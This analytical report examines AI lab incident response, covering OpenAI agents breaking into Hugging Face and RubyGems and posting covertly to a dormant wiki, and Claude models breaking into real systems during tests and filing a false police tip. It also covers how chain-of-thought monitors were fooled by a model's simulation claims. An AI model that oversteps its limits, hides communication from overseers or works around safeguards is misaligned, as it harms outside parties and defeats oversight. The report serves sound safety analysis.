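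But both alerts came from OpenAI's network security tool, and the rule applies to the system that monitors chains of thought. OpenAI doesn't say whether a network alert now has the same deadline. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, so the monitor has to rank an alert before the deadline applies. If it gives an alert a low rank, the target is to notify staff within 30 minutes, and there is no deadline for pausing anything. A mistaken first estimate of severity can therefore still delay the response, although the mistake would now be in the monitor's settings, which staff can test and correct between incidents.

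The rule also depends on people responding when paged. OpenAI is building software that would end a test if nobody responded within a short time, and tools that would find and halt every test of a given type across the company. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began on 11 July, so the page would have come by 10 July, about nine days before the alert that started the actual response.

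After the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour it had found, then tested them on the same incident. The test shows that the monitors can now detect this incident, but it is much weaker evidence that they would detect one that looks different.

Alerting staff also does not guarantee that they will pause a test. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test run. The extra warning would have helped only if combined with the 30-minute rule, and OpenAI has not published results for the two together, such as a drill in which staff received the alert without knowing the answer.

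OpenAI has not said how often the monitors page staff by mistake. Suppose a laboratory runs a million agent tasks a day and the monitor wrongly pages staff for one in 50,000. Staff would get 20 false pages a day, which would take ten hours to rule out if each took the full 30 minutes. Researchers would soon press for a higher alert threshold, or the people on call would start clearing alerts without checking them properly.

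OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Before the incident, it already monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong. The strongest evidence for the change is that it extends a working monitor to an area the monitor didn't cover, which should help whatever the next incident looks like.

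### The wiki incident

Another OpenAI incident involved similar behaviour but led to a different process. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective later found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

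Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. The company confirmed it only after that story appeared. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It classed the episode as misalignment and had no criteria for disclosing misalignment to the public.

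OpenAI may have been right that this was not a security incident, if nobody needs to break in to post on that wiki. But it should not have let that classification decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. The 17,000 unwanted posts could be a problem for the wiki's owner however OpenAI classifies its agents' motives. The resemblance to earlier behaviour is also a weak excuse, because agents that repeatedly find ways to communicate outside their limits are more worrying than agents that did so once. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents did it again while getting into Hugging Face.

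Employees' accounts suggest that classification was not the only reason for the silence. Unnamed staff told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not address the claim about executives. If the staff are right, better categories alone would not have led to disclosure.

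The EU Code of Practice has reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI announced its disclosure tracks on 16 September, 11 days after it confirmed the wiki incident. The tracks would probably have covered the incident because they apply to misalignment even without a security breach.

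### Anthropic revises its explanation

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It stopped all such tests the same day, as soon as staff saw records in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

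Anthropic stopped a whole class of tests within a day, before it had estimated the severity, when staff had suspicious records but no confirmed break-in. This shows that a laboratory can act that quickly on weak evidence. Anthropic had OpenAI's example to learn from, however, so comparing its response with that of OpenAI's staff in June would be unfair.

In all three incidents, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's explanation of why Claude then attacked real systems changed over the next six weeks.

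| Date | Anthropic's explanation | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | 3 |
| 31 August | An operational failure, plus "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task | 3 |
| 9 September | Misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness | 4 |

The first explanation, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), relied on Claude's chain of thought. Claude had repeatedly written there that it was in a simulation, so staff concluded that it believed this.

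Later, staff tested that conclusion on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried them most. They restarted the model from points partway through its record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

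Evidence from July that Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism also weakened. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but when staff reran that model from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking.

Anthropic says that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. Most of the facts it published in July held up, including the open internet connection and the three break-ins, but its explanation did not. A company can avoid this trade-off between speed and accuracy by publishing the facts early and leaving the cause blank, as the retailer's lawyer did with her staged report.

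The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. They then searched 481 million records, selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's tests also give reason for caution about OpenAI's monitoring claim. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, those that read the chain of thought afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore also needs at least one monitor that ignores that reasoning.

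Anthropic restarted its tests more cautiously than OpenAI did on 7 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it first built a monitor that blocks agents' escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. Its outside partners had to confirm before each test that the task was solvable, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish. Anthropic also paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and some of it was still awaiting manual review at the end of August. Unlike OpenAI's July restart, these measures addressed the agents' behaviour as well as the open connection.

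### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, while OpenAI's agents were still at large in its networks, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was using the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model filled in the tip form on a page about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

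Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it.

Most of the usual triggers for a response plan would have missed Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder. The model did not break in anywhere, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions barred logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change with further analysis. Its July report on the break-ins would have benefited from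 a similar caveat.

The tip is best classed as a near miss. Anthropic's October report described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which is a fair description of what happened. But a spam filter that Anthropic did not control prevented anything worse, and without it detectives might have spent days on an invented witness. The tip would rank at the bottom of a severity scale that counts only actual harm, but higher on one that also counts possible harm.

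Anthropic responded much more strongly than its severity estimate would suggest. On 9 October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and dropped some public tests or moved them offline, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The same report described agents that had run commands on a university's server and submitted a real government form. Each case was small, but together they suggested that Claude would often work around an obstacle instead of stopping. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the cases would count as one pattern, which justifies a response that no single case would.

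Anthropic also says that its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases in tests. This claim has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the tools' designers already knew about the test cases.

### Finding an incident takes longer than reporting it

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
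| Three break-ins by Claude | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | January | August | By 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

In each of these cases, the developer took longer to find the incident than to report it. A legal deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident can shorten only the reporting time. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the police tip, the police would still have waited up to 75 days instead of 81. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents. That should shorten the reporting time, but it does not help companies notice incidents sooner.

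Some other victims have waited even longer than the police did, as the co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained. OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' activity, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had published it. If a victim of the January break-in kept its logs for 90 days, it would have deleted them months before Anthropic found the incident.

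Anthropic took nine days to tell the police about the false tip and could have told them sooner. It only had to pass on one web form, a date and an apology, and staff could have done that before they understood why Claude had sent the tip. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. Preparing those notices together may explain the delay, in which case the police waited for work that had nothing to do with them.

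### Security or misalignment

OpenAI's staff treated the July compromise as a security problem and the wiki posts as a misalignment finding, but each incident needed both kinds of response. After the compromise, staff closed the security hole quickly but left the agents free to look for another. Classifying the wiki posts as a misalignment finding gave the company a reason not to tell outsiders about them.

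The category mattered much less for containment. Anthropic stopped its tests on the first day, then changed its mind about the cause twice, and stopping was right under every explanation.

A plan could start with questions that staff can answer on the first day, rather than with a category. One is whether the agent has touched a system outside the company. If it has, somebody starts preparing a notice to the system's owner. Another is whether the same agents will get the same task after the restart. If they will, both the security team and a person who studies model behaviour have to approve the restart. Staff can answer both questions without knowing what the agent intended. OpenAI's new protocol moves in this direction by bringing the teams together. But the protocol is part of the AI safety plan, and the company has a separate cybersecurity plan, so each plan needs an instruction to open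 the other.

These cases do not establish whether a written plan would have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI's plan at the time is private, so the on-call staff may have followed it, ignored it, or found nothing in it about agents. A new protocol would be a good remedy only in the last case. OpenAI also has not said how many similar alerts its staff let pass that spring without any harm. If there were thousands, the same judgement was nearly always right, and a rule requiring a pause each time would have caused thousands of mostly unnecessary pauses.

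Outside reviewers could answer some of this. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, which checked its main findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks of access to employees, who may share confidential information. A reviewer with that access could ask the people on call what information they had at the time, whether they opened a plan, and what they thought it allowed them to do.
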